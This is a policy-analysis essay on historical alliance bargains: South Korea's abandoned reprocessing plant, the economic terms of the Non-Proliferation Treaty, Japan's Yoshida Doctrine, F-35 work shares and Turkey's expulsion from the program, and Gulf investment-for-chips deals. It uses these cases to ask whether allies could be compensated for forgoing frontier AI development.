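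It is uncertain how far the threats then went. Sneider asked a South Korean official whether his country was prepared to jeopardize American technology and finance, along with a partnership that extended to "broad political and security areas." The British ambassador in Seoul recorded Sneider saying he had orders to tell Park that the United States would cut off all economic assistance and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea. According to an interview published in 1995, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld spoke in May 1976 of reviewing the entire relationship. Lanoszka finds no document in which American officials clearly threaten to end the alliance, and he thinks such a threat would not have been credible because carrying it out would have destabilized the whole region. Washington thus explicitly threatened to withhold the reactor money but only implied that the alliance was at risk, which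 supports Lanoszka's view of the case better than Gerzhoy's.

The United States also needed help from other suppliers. Canada would sell South Korea a power reactor only if it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jang finds that South Korea had agreed to ratify by early March 1975, before the United States applied meaningful pressure. France could have ignored Washington and built the plant. Choi and Lee describe a split between the French atomic energy commission, which wanted the export business, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who wanted American help with missile technology and held up approval.

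By December 1975, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), South Korea was asking for "concrete information" about the nuclear aid it might receive if it canceled the plant. It gave up the plant in January 1976 and signed the agreement for the Canadian reactor on January 26, as The Korea Times (2008) reported. Choi and Lee note that some historians think Park had been ready to stop for some time and was holding out for better terms. In return, the Ford administration shelved plans for further troop cuts, and South Korea received civil nuclear cooperation. A security guarantee alone was not enough to persuade South Korea, even though the United States had fought a war to defend it.

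Kissinger was too optimistic when he agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow," an exchange reported in History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. The Wilson Center dates the formal suspension of the weapons program to December 1976, and Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes proliferation activity after that date. One cause was President Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw all American ground troops. Carter wanted to tell Park that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but withdrawing the troops would leave him little to threaten with.

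A conversation in 1977 shows how unclear the guarantee was to some South Koreans. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to American diplomats that the United States might extend to his country the same "nuclear umbrella policy" that Japan enjoyed. South Korea had already been under that umbrella for years, with American nuclear weapons on its soil. Sneider said the misunderstanding surprised him, and the South Koreans suggested that the United States state its commitment publicly, as it did for Japan.

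### West Germany and the treaty's economic terms

South Korea's dispute with Washington was partly commercial. West Germany had raised the same issue a decade earlier, while the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West German companies were starting to build power reactors and hoped to export them. In 1968, the year the treaty opened for signature, Siemens won a contract to build Argentina's first nuclear power plant.

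The West Germans feared that international inspectors, some of them from the Soviet bloc, would learn industrial secrets. The draft treaty exempted the nuclear powers from inspection, so American and British competitors would not face the same risk or expense. West German officials also worried that the ban on weapons might expand to cover anything that could help make them, including reprocessing, uranium enrichment and the fast breeder reactors then in development, which many engineers saw as the future of the industry. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

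No security guarantee could answer these complaints, because they were not about security. The negotiators answered them with economic terms:

- Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It also commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so to help develop peaceful uses in states without nuclear weapons.
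- Article III requires inspectors to avoid hampering members' economic or technological development.
- Article V promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbors. The price was to be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research and development.

In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to international inspection, so that American companies would face the same scrutiny as their West German competitors. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the European Community's nuclear inspectorate keep a role. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it on May 2, 1975. The following month it agreed to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States disliked the sale and obtained tighter safeguards, but the deal went ahead.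 It suggests the kind of commercial interest the West Germans had been protecting.

The nuclear case offers only a narrow lesson for other technologies. The bomb had little economic value, but negotiators still had to add an economic term to cover civilian reactors, which were valuable. Security guarantees and pressure addressed the demand for weapons, and nobody expected them to make up for lost reactor sales as well.

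### If the economic promise was weak, did it matter?

A skeptic can reply that suppliers never fully honored Article IV and that hardly anyone left. The treaty was only five years old when the main exporters, meeting in London, agreed to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. South Korea was a member by then, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had approved safeguards for its French plant, but it still had to give the plant up. The Habib and Lord memorandum records that the State Department's own science bureau questioned how far the United States could "legitimately go" in pressing a treaty member to abandon a small plant that looked consistent with peaceful use. South Korea stayed in the treaty nonetheless. So have nearly all of its roughly 190 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. If members accepted an economic promise that was only partly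 kept, perhaps they stayed mainly because of security and pressure, and the promise mattered little.

This reply has some force, but it treats all civil nuclear technology as one thing. Exporters withheld the parts closest to a bomb, which had little commercial value, and went on selling reactors and fuel, which were worth a great deal. When American diplomats raised the South Korean plant with Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior French nuclear official, he said that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales." South Korea lost a pilot plant but kept its access to Kori-2 and a Canadian reactor. A country that could not afford a reactor got less out of Article IV, but it also had less of a nuclear industry to give up. The history suggests that members will tolerate a partly broken economic promise when what is withheld has little commercial value. It does not show what they would have done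 if exporters had withheld the reactors.

Civil nuclear supply also gave members something to lose. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that nuclear energy programs create political obstacles to building weapons, and the Kori-2 loan was one such obstacle. However, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report Brown and Kaplow's finding that technical cooperation through the International Atomic Energy Agency raises the risk of proliferation. Both effects can occur, because a reactor program trains people who could work on a bomb and also makes the country dependent on foreign suppliers who would object.

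South Korea never dropped its claim to the enrichment and reprocessing technology that the exporters withheld. It now exports reactors itself, and its officials have long complained that Japan may reprocess used fuel while South Korea may not. A revised nuclear agreement in 2015 allowed some research on used fuel but kept enrichment and reprocessing subject to American consent. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park, 2025) argues for going further and presents this as a partnership for a "carbon-neutral era."

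In November 2025 the two governments published a joint fact sheet in which the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. It also reaffirmed extended deterrence, approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, and set out $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. It gave no date for an enrichment plant. Fifty years after the dispute over the French plant, South Korea had a security guarantee but was still bargaining over the economic value of nuclear technology, now with investment to offer in return.

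Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, traces how President Yoon Suk-yeol brought the debate over a South Korean bomb to the presidential level in 2023. North Korea's arsenal was the main cause of the debate, and doubts about American protection intensified it. That year's Washington Declaration, which promised South Korea closer consultation on American nuclear planning, calmed the debate without ending it. Dalton (2026) finds that officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the merits of nuclear weapons for American allies, an idea he considers specious. An enrichment plant would settle much of South Korea's commercial grievance, but it would also shorten the time the country needs to build a bomb.

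## Japan's exchange of rearmament for growth under the Yoshida Doctrine

Japan is the best-known example of a country that grew rich under American protection. Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister for most of the years from 1946 to 1954, accepted American bases and protection, kept Japan's own forces small, and put economic recovery first, a policy scholars later called the Yoshida Doctrine. Japan gave up arms but not industry, while an ally that promised not to build frontier AI would be giving up part of its industry. This difference weakens the argument, which supporters of restraint on AI could make, that Japan proves an ally can prosper while leaving a dangerous capability to its protector.

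### What Yoshida accepted in 1951

Allied forces still occupied Japan in early 1951, and its 1947 constitution renounced war. Yoshida wanted the occupation to end, and the American military wanted to keep bases in Japan afterwards. Sugita (2016), in *The Yoshida Doctrine as a Myth*, describes how both got what they wanted. In May 1950 the finance minister, Ikeda Hayato, took a secret message from Yoshida to Washington that Japan wanted an early peace treaty and would find a way to offer bases if the Americans hesitated to ask for them. Two months later Yoshida told a parliamentary committee that he opposed leasing bases to any foreign country.

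The American envoy, John Foster Dulles, came to Tokyo in January 1951 hoping for at least a token military contribution. Yoshida's aide Shirasu Jiro instead suggested that the United States "utilize Japanese industrial capacity to the full." On February 3 Japan partly gave way and proposed land and sea forces of 50,000, on top of the 75,000-man police reserve the occupation authorities had ordered the year before. According to *Deconstructing the 'Yoshida Doctrine'* (Hoshiro 2022), Yoshida asked the Americans to keep the proposal secret, and even the managers of his own party did not know about it.

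Dulles had described the American draft as giving the United States the right to keep "as much force as we wanted, anywhere we wanted." The security treaty of September 1951 gave Japan no guarantee in return, since it allowed American forces to help defend the country but did not oblige them to. The United States made an explicit commitment only in the revised treaty of 1960, so for nine years Japan relied mainly on the presence of American troops.

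The United States asked for more in October 1953, when it made military aid conditional on rearmament. American negotiators wanted 345,000 troops, Ikeda offered 180,000, and they never agreed on a number. Documents released in the 1990s show that the Eisenhower administration had already decided, without telling the Japanese, not to increase the pressure, although later accounts presented the outcome as a second successful refusal.

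### What the economy gained

Japan's economy grew by more than 9% a year between 1955 and 1972, more than quadrupling in size. The alliance first helped by supplying dollars. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the American military bought supplies and services in Japan, and Sugita puts this special procurement at about $500 million a year until 1961. Japan's exports earned only about $1.3 billion a year in the early 1950s. The procurement money paid for a large trade deficit, which allowed Japan to import the raw materials and machinery its factories needed.

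Japan also gained customers. The United States sponsored Japan's 1955 entry into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, even though Britain and several other members refused to give Japan full trading rights. During the 1960s the United States bought between a quarter and a third of Japan's exports. Some of these sales made up for business that Japan had lost through the alliance, because for part of the 1950s Washington had Japan restrict trade with China more tightly than Western Europe did.

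American companies also sold technology. Toray bought the rights to nylon from DuPont in 1951. The company that became Sony licensed the transistor from Western Electric in 1953 and was selling transistor radios two years later.

Low defense spending is the most commonly cited gain, but it came later than the name "Yoshida Doctrine" implies. Hoshiro finds that military spending exceeded 2% of GDP only under Yoshida and early in his successor's term, and about half of Yoshida's total went toward the cost of American forces. Spending then fell to around 1% and stayed there. The cabinet made 1% a formal ceiling in 1976 and dropped it about a decade later, with little effect on spending. In 1995, spending was 0.96% of GDP, according to Chai's *Entrenching the Yoshida Defense Doctrine*. As late as 2020, the initial defense budget was just over 0.9%, compared with 2.6% in South Korea and 3.1% in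 the United States, according to Kamiya's *日米同盟のこれから* (The Future of the Japan–US Alliance).

### How much did light armament explain?

Yoshida never announced a doctrine. The political scientist Nishihara Masashi coined the term in 1977, and others took it up in the 1980s, when members of Congress were accusing Japan of free-riding. Hoshiro argues that these scholars were defending the Japan of their own day and read its policy back into the 1950s. Yoshida did not object to a national army once Japan could afford one. Sugita objects that a defeated country could not have imposed such a policy on the United States, and argues that Yoshida succeeded because Washington wanted bases more than Japanese soldiers and distrusted a strongly armed Japan.

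Even if the doctrine was a later invention, Japanese officials at the time did see a choice between weapons and factories. In 1952 Keidanren, the main business federation, set up a defense production committee that planned for thirty army divisions within six years. The finance ministry and the Bank of Japan objected that arms would absorb scarce capital, and Yoshida backed them.

It is harder to show that the alliance made the low spending possible. Hoshiro tested whether military spending in many countries between 1952 and 2000 depended on having an American alliance, on whether only the United States was obliged to help, or on the number of American troops in the country. None of these had a detectable effect after allowing for GDP, enemies' spending, the previous year's budget and other factors. The test may be too strict, because the previous year's budget already reflects an alliance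 that has lasted for decades. But Takabatake's *日米同盟の補完性* (The Complementarity of the Japan–US Alliance), which studied Japan alone from 1979 to 2020, also found that American forces added to Japan's defense effort and did not replace it. Neither study could observe what Japan would have spent without the alliance.

Hoshiro is more persuasive on growth. Economists attribute the boom to private investment, rising productivity, workers moving into industry, and consumers buying durable goods. Military restraint contributed by leaving the government with a surplus that added to national savings, but the extra savings helped only because companies wanted to invest so much. After 1990, Japan's economy stagnated even though defense spending was still about 1% of GDP.

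A rough calculation suggests that spending 3% of GDP on defense instead of 1% would have lowered Japan's growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year and left its economy about a tenth smaller in 1972. This assumes that all the extra money would have come out of investment and that each yen of investment raised annual output by a third of a yen. The loss would have been substantial, but Japan would still have grown by more than 8% a year.

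Hoshiro points out that South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly while spending heavily on their armed forces. Both also had American protection and sold to the American market. The comparison suggests that customers and technology did more for Japan than the money it saved on defense.

### What defense without the alliance would cost

The most cited Japanese estimate of the cost of ending the alliance comes from a 2012 book by Takeda Yasuhiro and Muto Isao, professors at Japan's National Defense Academy. They assumed that American forces left and Japan bought conventional replacements. They put the equipment at about ¥4.2 trillion, including ¥1.8 trillion for an aircraft carrier force, ¥1.1 trillion for fighters able to attack targets on land, and ¥0.8 trillion for intelligence satellites. They added ¥20–21 trillion in wider economic damage, mostly from reduced trade and falls in Japanese shares,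 government bonds and the yen.

The total of ¥24–25.5 trillion was about five times the defense budget of the time. It combines one-time purchases, such as a carrier, with trade losses that could recur every year, so it is not an annual defense bill. The market losses are the most speculative part because they depend on how frightened investors would be. More than four-fifths of the total is economic damage, so even in this study most of the alliance's value to Japan lies outside the military budget.

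In 2019, Takeda estimated the cost of a more modest scenario, in which Japan kept the alliance but took over more of its own missile, sea-lane and island defense. He spread the cost of the equipment over its useful life and got a total of about ¥1.7 trillion a year. In 2020, the Japanese press reported an American military specialist's estimate that replacing all the American forces stationed in Japan would cost $85.3 billion, or about ¥9.4 trillion.

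| Estimate | What Japan would have to replace | Cost | Share of GDP at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeda, 2019 | Some American roles, with the alliance intact | ¥1.7 trillion a year | 0.3% |
| Takeda and Muto, 2012, equipment only | American conventional forces | ¥4.2 trillion | under 1% |
| American specialist, 2020 | All American forces stationed in Japan | ¥9.4 trillion | 1.7% |
| Takeda and Muto, 2012, with economic damage | The whole alliance | ¥24–25.5 trillion | about 5% |

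These totals exclude the cost of a Japanese nuclear arsenal. The Korea Times' *Cost benefit analysis for nuclear debate in Japan* (2025) argues that Japan would need several kinds of nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and that it could not pay for them by cutting conventional forces. Replacing American nuclear protection would therefore increase every total.

In *Paternalism and Dependence*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute that called for an end to the alliance, Carpenter (1995) estimated that the United States had spent about $900 billion subsidizing Japan's defense since the early 1950s, or roughly $20 billion a year. This figure doesn't show how much Japan saved, because without the alliance Japan might have bought much less defense for itself or made peace with its neighbors on worse terms.

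The military rows matter most for an ally weighing restraint on AI, because an offer that includes only protection replaces military spending. An ally that loses half a percentage point of growth a year is worse off from year 6 if protection saves it 3% of GDP a year, but from year 4 if protection saves it 1.7%.

### What Japan kept

In 1951 Japan gave up military power, which the United States then supplied. The American guarantee replaced what Japan had given up, and Japan could put its capital and engineers into steel, ships and electronics. An ally that renounced frontier AI would keep its army but give up income, and more military protection would not replace that income. Japan has not promised to renounce frontier AI. It sponsors its own models and has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

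American officials in the 1950s did not believe that protection alone would keep Japan aligned with the United States, even though American troops were stationed throughout the country and Japan had few alternatives. Sugita cites a State Department intelligence study which concluded that the United States would have to ensure both Japan's security and its prosperity, or Japan might drift toward neutrality. In 1954 the American embassy reported more bluntly that Japan meant to get "every possible advantage at the minimum cost" from the relationship.

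Japan lost some industry. The occupation banned aircraft production until 1952, and later governments restricted arms exports, so Japanese companies lost sales and perhaps some civilian uses of military technology. Japan could absorb these losses because its engineers had other growing industries to work in. An ally that gave up frontier AI would also have other industries, but many of them might come to depend on the technology it had agreed not to build.

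The history also supports the view that an ally can do well by buying access. Sony did not invent the transistor, and Japan grew faster than the United States, where it was invented. But Sony's license let its engineers make and improve transistors and sell the products in America, whereas a subscription to an AI model provides only the model's output, for as long as the supplier allows it. An open-weight model is closer to what Sony bought, because a company can modify it.

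Japan could also rearm later, because it had kept the industry, skills and tax revenue it would need, and it is now using them to do so.

### Protection at a higher price

Kishida Fumio's government decided in 2022 to raise defense spending to 2% of GDP by fiscal 2027. Ono (2026), in *在日米軍駐留経費を考える* (Considering the Cost of Stationing US Forces in Japan), reports that Takaichi Sanae's government, which took office in October 2025, brought the deadline forward to fiscal 2025. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026), the defense budget for fiscal 2026 exceeded ¥9 trillion for the first time, and the total is about ¥11 trillion with related spending elsewhere in the government.

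American complaints are much older than this buildup. In 1981 one congressman proposed that Japan pay the United States 2% of its national product as a security tax. Watanabe (2019), in *日米同盟* (The Japan–US Alliance), recounts that in 1987 Donald Trump, then a property developer, spent $94,801 on newspaper advertisements calling on Japan and other countries to pay. Japan gave $13 billion toward the Gulf War of 1991 but sent no troops to fight. According to Watanabe, Japan covers more than 70% of the cost of American forces in the country, although the share is closer to half including the troops' pay.

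During Trump's first term, Washington reportedly asked Japan to quadruple these payments. Kamiya calculated that this would cost about ¥600 billion more a year, and argued that Japan should spend the money on its own forces instead. Ono expects Washington to press for both higher defense budgets and larger payments for bases. In June 2025 the Pentagon said Asian allies should aim to spend 5% of GDP on defense, the target NATO was about to adopt.

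These demands reduce what a guarantee saves. An ally that would need to spend 4% of GDP on defense without a guarantee saves 3% of GDP if its protector accepts 1%, but only 1% if the protector insists on 3%. Washington's demands don't account for all of Japan's increase, however. NIDS, the defense ministry's research institute, estimated in 2022 that Japan might need ¥10 trillion a year just to keep its spending at a third of China's. Without allies, Japan would face the same Chinese buildup and would probably have to spend even more, so the guarantee may still save it a great deal.

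Japan now pays for access to the American market as well as for protection. In the 1950s the United States opened that market partly to keep Japan in the Western camp. In July 2025 Japan agreed to $550 billion of investment in the United States in a deal that lowered American tariffs on Japanese goods. The Brussels research center CSDS (2025) describes "tariffs and troops" as a dual pressure on Japan.

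Japanese officials increasingly present defense spending as a way to support growth. An expert panel convened by Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) called for targets that would create a virtuous cycle between a stronger defense and a stronger economy. In 1952, by contrast, the finance ministry treated weapons as a drain on scarce capital. In the United States, the Heritage Foundation's *Japanese National Security Strategy and Spending* (2026) urges Washington to prioritize sharing technology and jointly producing weapons with Japan.

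## Work shares and offsets in the F-35 fighter program

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that eight allies helped pay to develop. In return they got some influence over the design and a chance to make parts for it, so the program combined military and economic benefits. Supporters of a similar bargain for AI would need to know how much the work was worth and how easily a partner could lose it.

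### Paying in and winning work

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described what each side wanted. In GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), the United States expected partners to lower its costs and open up their industries. The partners expected a defined influence over the aircraft's requirements, closer relations with American aerospace companies, and access to program data. The F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program listed what each country agreed to contribute to development:

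| Partner | Signed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January 2001 | $2 billion |
| Italy | June 2002 | $1 billion |
| Netherlands | June 2002 | $800 million |
| Turkey | June 2002 | $175 million |
| Canada | February 2002 | $150 million |
| Australia | October 2002 | $150 million |
| Denmark | May 2002 | $125 million |
| Norway | June 2002 | $125 million |

These pledges total about $4.5 billion. According to FlightGlobal, the program office was counting on partners for 17% of development contracts worth $23 billion. Costs then rose steeply, and the 2021 edition of GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* put development at $56.6 billion. The original pledges would cover only 8% of that amount.

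This arrangement differs from an offset, in which an arms seller promises work, investment or technology to the buyer's economy as a condition of the sale, usually worth a set share of the contract's value. The F-35 partners had no such quota. Their companies had to bid for work, and the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, was supposed to choose the best value, although it reserved some packages for companies in particular countries.

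In 2019 the program's chief said that each partner's share of the supply work was roughly in line with the number of jets it was buying (Katz and Bertuca 2019, *F-35 PEO*). The match was loose. Turkey planned to buy 100 of about 3,100 aircraft, or 3%, but had an estimated 6–7% of the work, and Britain's share of the work was even larger relative to its purchases.

South Korea, which was never a partner, bought 40 F-35s in 2014 with a conventional offset. Lockheed Martin promised to help with a fighter that South Korea was designing, but in 2015 the American government refused to export four of the promised technologies, including an advanced radar. South Korean engineers then developed their own versions.

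### What the work was worth

Britain has the best-documented results. The National Audit Office, which audits Britain's public spending, reports in *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) that British companies make at least 15% of every F-35 by value, while Britain is buying under 5% of the jets. These companies have won about £22 billion of contracts, and the government has spent about £11 billion on its F-35s, so the auditor concludes that the industrial benefits have been twice the government's investment.

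That ratio compares companies' sales with government spending, which are different things. Some of the £22 billion pays for imported materials, and many of the engineers would have found other work. If, for illustration, 40% of the sales became British wages and profits, and four-fifths of that would have been earned elsewhere, the net gain would be about £1.8 billion. But the £11 billion also bought Britain a fleet of fighters, so it would be wrong to count all of it as the price of the contracts.

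Spread over the 24 years since Britain joined, even the full £22 billion comes to about £0.9 billion a year, or 0.03% of British GDP. If giving up frontier AI lowered Britain's growth by half a percentage point, the loss would be about £15 billion in the first year and would grow each year after that. The most successful partner in the largest fighter program therefore earned far too little from it to cover such a loss.

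Italy chose to own an F-35 factory, and its government spent about €800 million on the plant at Cameri, in the northwest. The plant assembles Italian and Dutch F-35s and builds wings. This keeps skilled work in Italy, but the amount depends on how many jets European governments order.

The Netherlands tried to recover its contribution directly. Dutch companies, which make products such as wiring and movable wing parts, agreed to pay the state a percentage of their F-35 sales. This is unusual because taxpayers, who funded the entry fee, get a share of what the companies earn. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *The financial aspects of participation* describes membership as both a cost and a source of income, and separates the country's role as a partner from its role as a purchaser.

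Norway used the program to develop its own product, the Joint Strike Missile, which the Norwegian company Kongsberg designed to fit inside the F-35. Kongsberg has since sold the missile to Japan, Australia and the United States. Companies that make parts for the F-35 depend on Lockheed Martin for orders, but Kongsberg can sell to any country that flies the jet, as long as Washington allows the missile on it.

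### Do offsets compensate the buyer?

Economists are mostly skeptical of offsets. Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne, who have collected case studies from many countries, concluded that offset deals generally cost more than buying the same weapons off the shelf and create little lasting employment. They also found that, with few exceptions, the deals do not transfer significant technology.

A seller has an incentive to hire a local company even without an offset if that company is the cheapest supplier. If it is not, hiring it raises the seller's costs, and the seller can add them to the price, so the buyer pays for its own compensation. An offset can still be worthwhile if a capable company only needs a first order to prove itself, but governments have to pick such companies correctly, and they often choose partly to win votes.

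The F-35 program avoids part of this problem by using competition, and the British results look better than the usual record of offsets. But Britain already had Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, two of the world's leading aerospace companies, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the terms of the partnership. The National Audit Office says the defense ministry does not record some benefits, such as what British companies learn from the work, so the skeptics may be underestimating those benefits.

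### What partners did not get

Partners paid for a place in the program, but the United States kept control of it. In 2009 an American program official said no foreign partner would receive the F-35's full source code, the human-readable instructions behind its software. A country without that code has to ask the F-35 program to change the software. Military Periscope's *F-35 Lightning II* lists limits on exported software among the partners' concerns, along with delays, rising costs and work shares.

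Britain had the strongest position of any partner. Its early payment gave it 25% of the votes on design and development decisions during the original development phase, and it has 38 staff in the Washington program office, more than any other partner. The United States also agreed that Britain could decide where and how to use its own jets. Yet the National Audit Office describes Britain's influence as limited and calls it a minor partner relative to the United States.

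Britain wanted its Meteor and Spear 3 missiles on the F-35 by December 2024, but now expects both in full service in the early 2030s. British suppliers and contracts caused some of the delay. But Britain also depends on the F-35 program office for laboratories and test aircraft, and the program gave Meteor a low priority. Both missiles depend on a set of upgrades called Block 4, which GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found had years of delays and cost growth.

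Making 15% of an American fighter does not give a country an independent design industry. Britain and Italy are now developing another fighter with Japan, partly to keep their ability to design and modify fighters themselves.

### How Turkey lost its place

Turkey joined the F-35 program in 2002 and later agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defense system. American officials feared that the system's radars would collect information on how to detect the F-35. In June 2019 the Pentagon warned that it would stop training Turkish personnel by July 31 unless Turkey canceled the purchase. "None of the steps we are taking are irreversible," said Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, according to the US Department of Defense. Russian deliveries began in July, and the United States removed Turkey from the program within days.

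Turkey lost its planned fleet and its factories' future orders. It had pledged $175 million for development and had also paid for aircraft, some of them already built. The United States kept those jets. Lord valued the work already assigned to ten Turkish suppliers at more than $1 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *Lockheed*. She expected Turkey to lose about $9 billion over the life of the program.

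The work was varied and technically demanding. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, lists cockpit displays, landing gear, engine components and the center section of the fuselage. But Turkish Aerospace Industries was a second source for the center fuselage, so another company already knew how to make it.

Moving everything else took time. Before the removal, the program's chief had warned that losing Turkish suppliers could delay 50 to 75 aircraft over two years. Lord said that the United States would spend $500–600 million on one-time engineering to move the work by March 2020, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The 2020 edition of GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* explains what happened next:

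- Turkish companies made 1,005 parts, and for some of them there was no other supplier.
- By December 2019 the program had found a new supplier for every part, although about 15 parts had not reached the necessary production rate.
- The Pentagon stopped new orders after March 2020 but arranged to keep accepting Turkish parts for aircraft due through 2022, partly to avoid delays and extra costs.
- A program official warned that the new suppliers might charge more.

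Turkish factories kept some work for about three years after the country lost its right to the jets, because the program still needed those factories. This gave Turkey leverage, but only temporarily. Moving production cost about 0.15% of the program's $398 billion acquisition cost, which the United States could easily afford to show its opposition to the S-400. The other partners also paid a little more. Removing Turkey's 100 aircraft from the total raised Britain's share of certain development costs from 4.47% to 4.62%.

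Turkey remained a NATO member throughout, and its security guarantee stayed in force, but the guarantee did not protect its contracts. An ally that accepted work shares in exchange for restraint would face the same risk, because its protector could end the economic part of the bargain over an unrelated dispute while keeping the military part in place.

In July 2026 President Trump said that he would lift sanctions on Turkey and might sell it F-35s (Pamuk and Hayatsever 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On December 1 he announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of its S-400s. The State Department then told Newdick that Turkey's eligibility had not changed, because American law bars the sale while Turkey has the system. Neither government has announced who will take the S-400s. Even if Turkey gets the jets, other companies now have its former work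 on the F-35 program.

### The "kill switch" and Canada's review

In early 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and some Europeans began to ask whether it could also disable their F-35s remotely. The program office denied that the jet has a kill switch, and no public evidence of one has emerged.

A kill switch would add little to the control the United States already has. The National Audit Office reports that the American government owns the shared stock of spare parts, including those stored in Britain, until a partner fits them to an aircraft. The American government also owns the information system that shows when maintenance is due. In 2024 Britain's F-35s were available for at least one type of mission only about half as often as the defense ministry wanted, mainly because of a British shortage of engineers and a worldwide shortage of parts. Nobody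 had deliberately interrupted Britain's support, but doing so could presumably ground many more jets within months.

Canada's dispute is about trade as well as control. Soon after taking office in 2025, during an American trade war against Canada, Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review of Canada's plan to buy 88 F-35s. The review was still open in late October 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (2026). Canada had committed money for at least 16 jets and received two. The defense minister said the government was weighing industrial benefits, among other factors.

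The Swedish company Saab has offered to build its Gripen fighter in Canada if the government orders at least 40. Buckby (2026), in *Sorry, F-35*, reports that Saab has raised its promise from 6,000 jobs to as many as 10,000, and that half of the work on the Gripen and a surveillance plane would be done in Quebec. Saab has also agreed to work with several leading Canadian aerospace companies, according to Pugliese (2026), in *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*.

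The research on offsets gives reason to be wary of these numbers, which come from the seller. A new assembly line is also expensive for an order of 40 aircraft. The current Gripen has an American engine, so Canada would still need Washington's cooperation. Canada would get more work and perhaps more control over modifications, but a less stealthy aircraft.

### What could allies build in AI?

Work on a fighter is easy to divide because companies in different countries can make its thousands of parts separately and then assemble them. A frontier model is a single set of parameters, which one company usually trains in a small number of data centers, so nobody can assign Norway 2% of the parameters to make. An ally could contribute researchers, training data or safety testing, and some proposals for joint AI projects would give it a share in the whole model. But most of the work that governments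 could divide is in chips, electricity, data centers and applications rather than in the model itself.

Allies already do much of the chip work. South Korean companies make memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. They won this business by being good at it, so the United States cannot offer it as a reward for restraint. It could promise not to pressure companies into moving the work to America, which would matter to South Korea but not to an ally without a chip industry.

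Data centers are more like the plant at Cameri, because they are large and visible and a government can negotiate over where they go. But they employ few people once they are running, and much of the money spent on them goes to chipmakers. A host's leverage may also be weaker than Turkey's was. Replacing Turkey's 1,005 parts took years, whereas an AI company with spare capacity elsewhere could redirect its customers' requests almost immediately. A very large training site would be harder to replace, as would one in a country with unusually cheap and plentiful power.

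Applications are probably worth more than either, and nobody has to allocate them. A Danish company that builds medical software on an American model needs customers and reliable access to the model. If it loses access, it may be able to switch to an open-weight model, though its product might get worse. The Turkish landing-gear makers lacked a similar option because they had no other stealth fighter to supply.

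Work shares in AI could be worth much more than those in the F-35 program. A 15% share of the $286 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025 would be about $43 billion, or more than 1% of British GDP. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the $286 billion is investment in companies, not orders for suppliers. It is unclear who would allocate the work. The American government could set the terms for the F-35 because it was buying most of the aircraft, but AI companies sell mainly to private customers and choose their own suppliers. The government would have to pay or compel them to favor allied suppliers, and if those suppliers were more expensive, AI would cost more for everyone, including the allies.

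An ally could try to negotiate better exit terms than Turkey had, such as several years' notice, refunds for anything it had paid for, and a copy of the model on its own computers. The copy would be the closest equivalent to a fighter at its own base, but it would not need spare parts because a model's parameters do not wear out. The ally could run it for as long as it had working chips, even as newer models overtook it. AI companies would resist, because keeping another copy abroad would increase the risk of theft.

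## The Gulf states' exchange of investment for AI chips and protection

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have bargained with Washington over AI and defense at the same time. Both governments wanted AI chips on their own soil, while most buyers of AI are content to use models over the internet. The United States had restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to both countries since 2023 because officials feared the chips would end up in China. The two governments had cheap energy and a great deal of money, and in 2025 they offered to invest that money in the United States.

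### Investment in exchange for chips

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025 and secured $600 billion in Saudi investment pledges. On May 15, he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 will build the campus and run it with several American companies. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, controls G42. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion.

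The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report from October 2025, describes a deal in which the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in America over ten years, or about a quarter of its GDP each year. It has not broken that pledge down by project, so the real total may be far lower.

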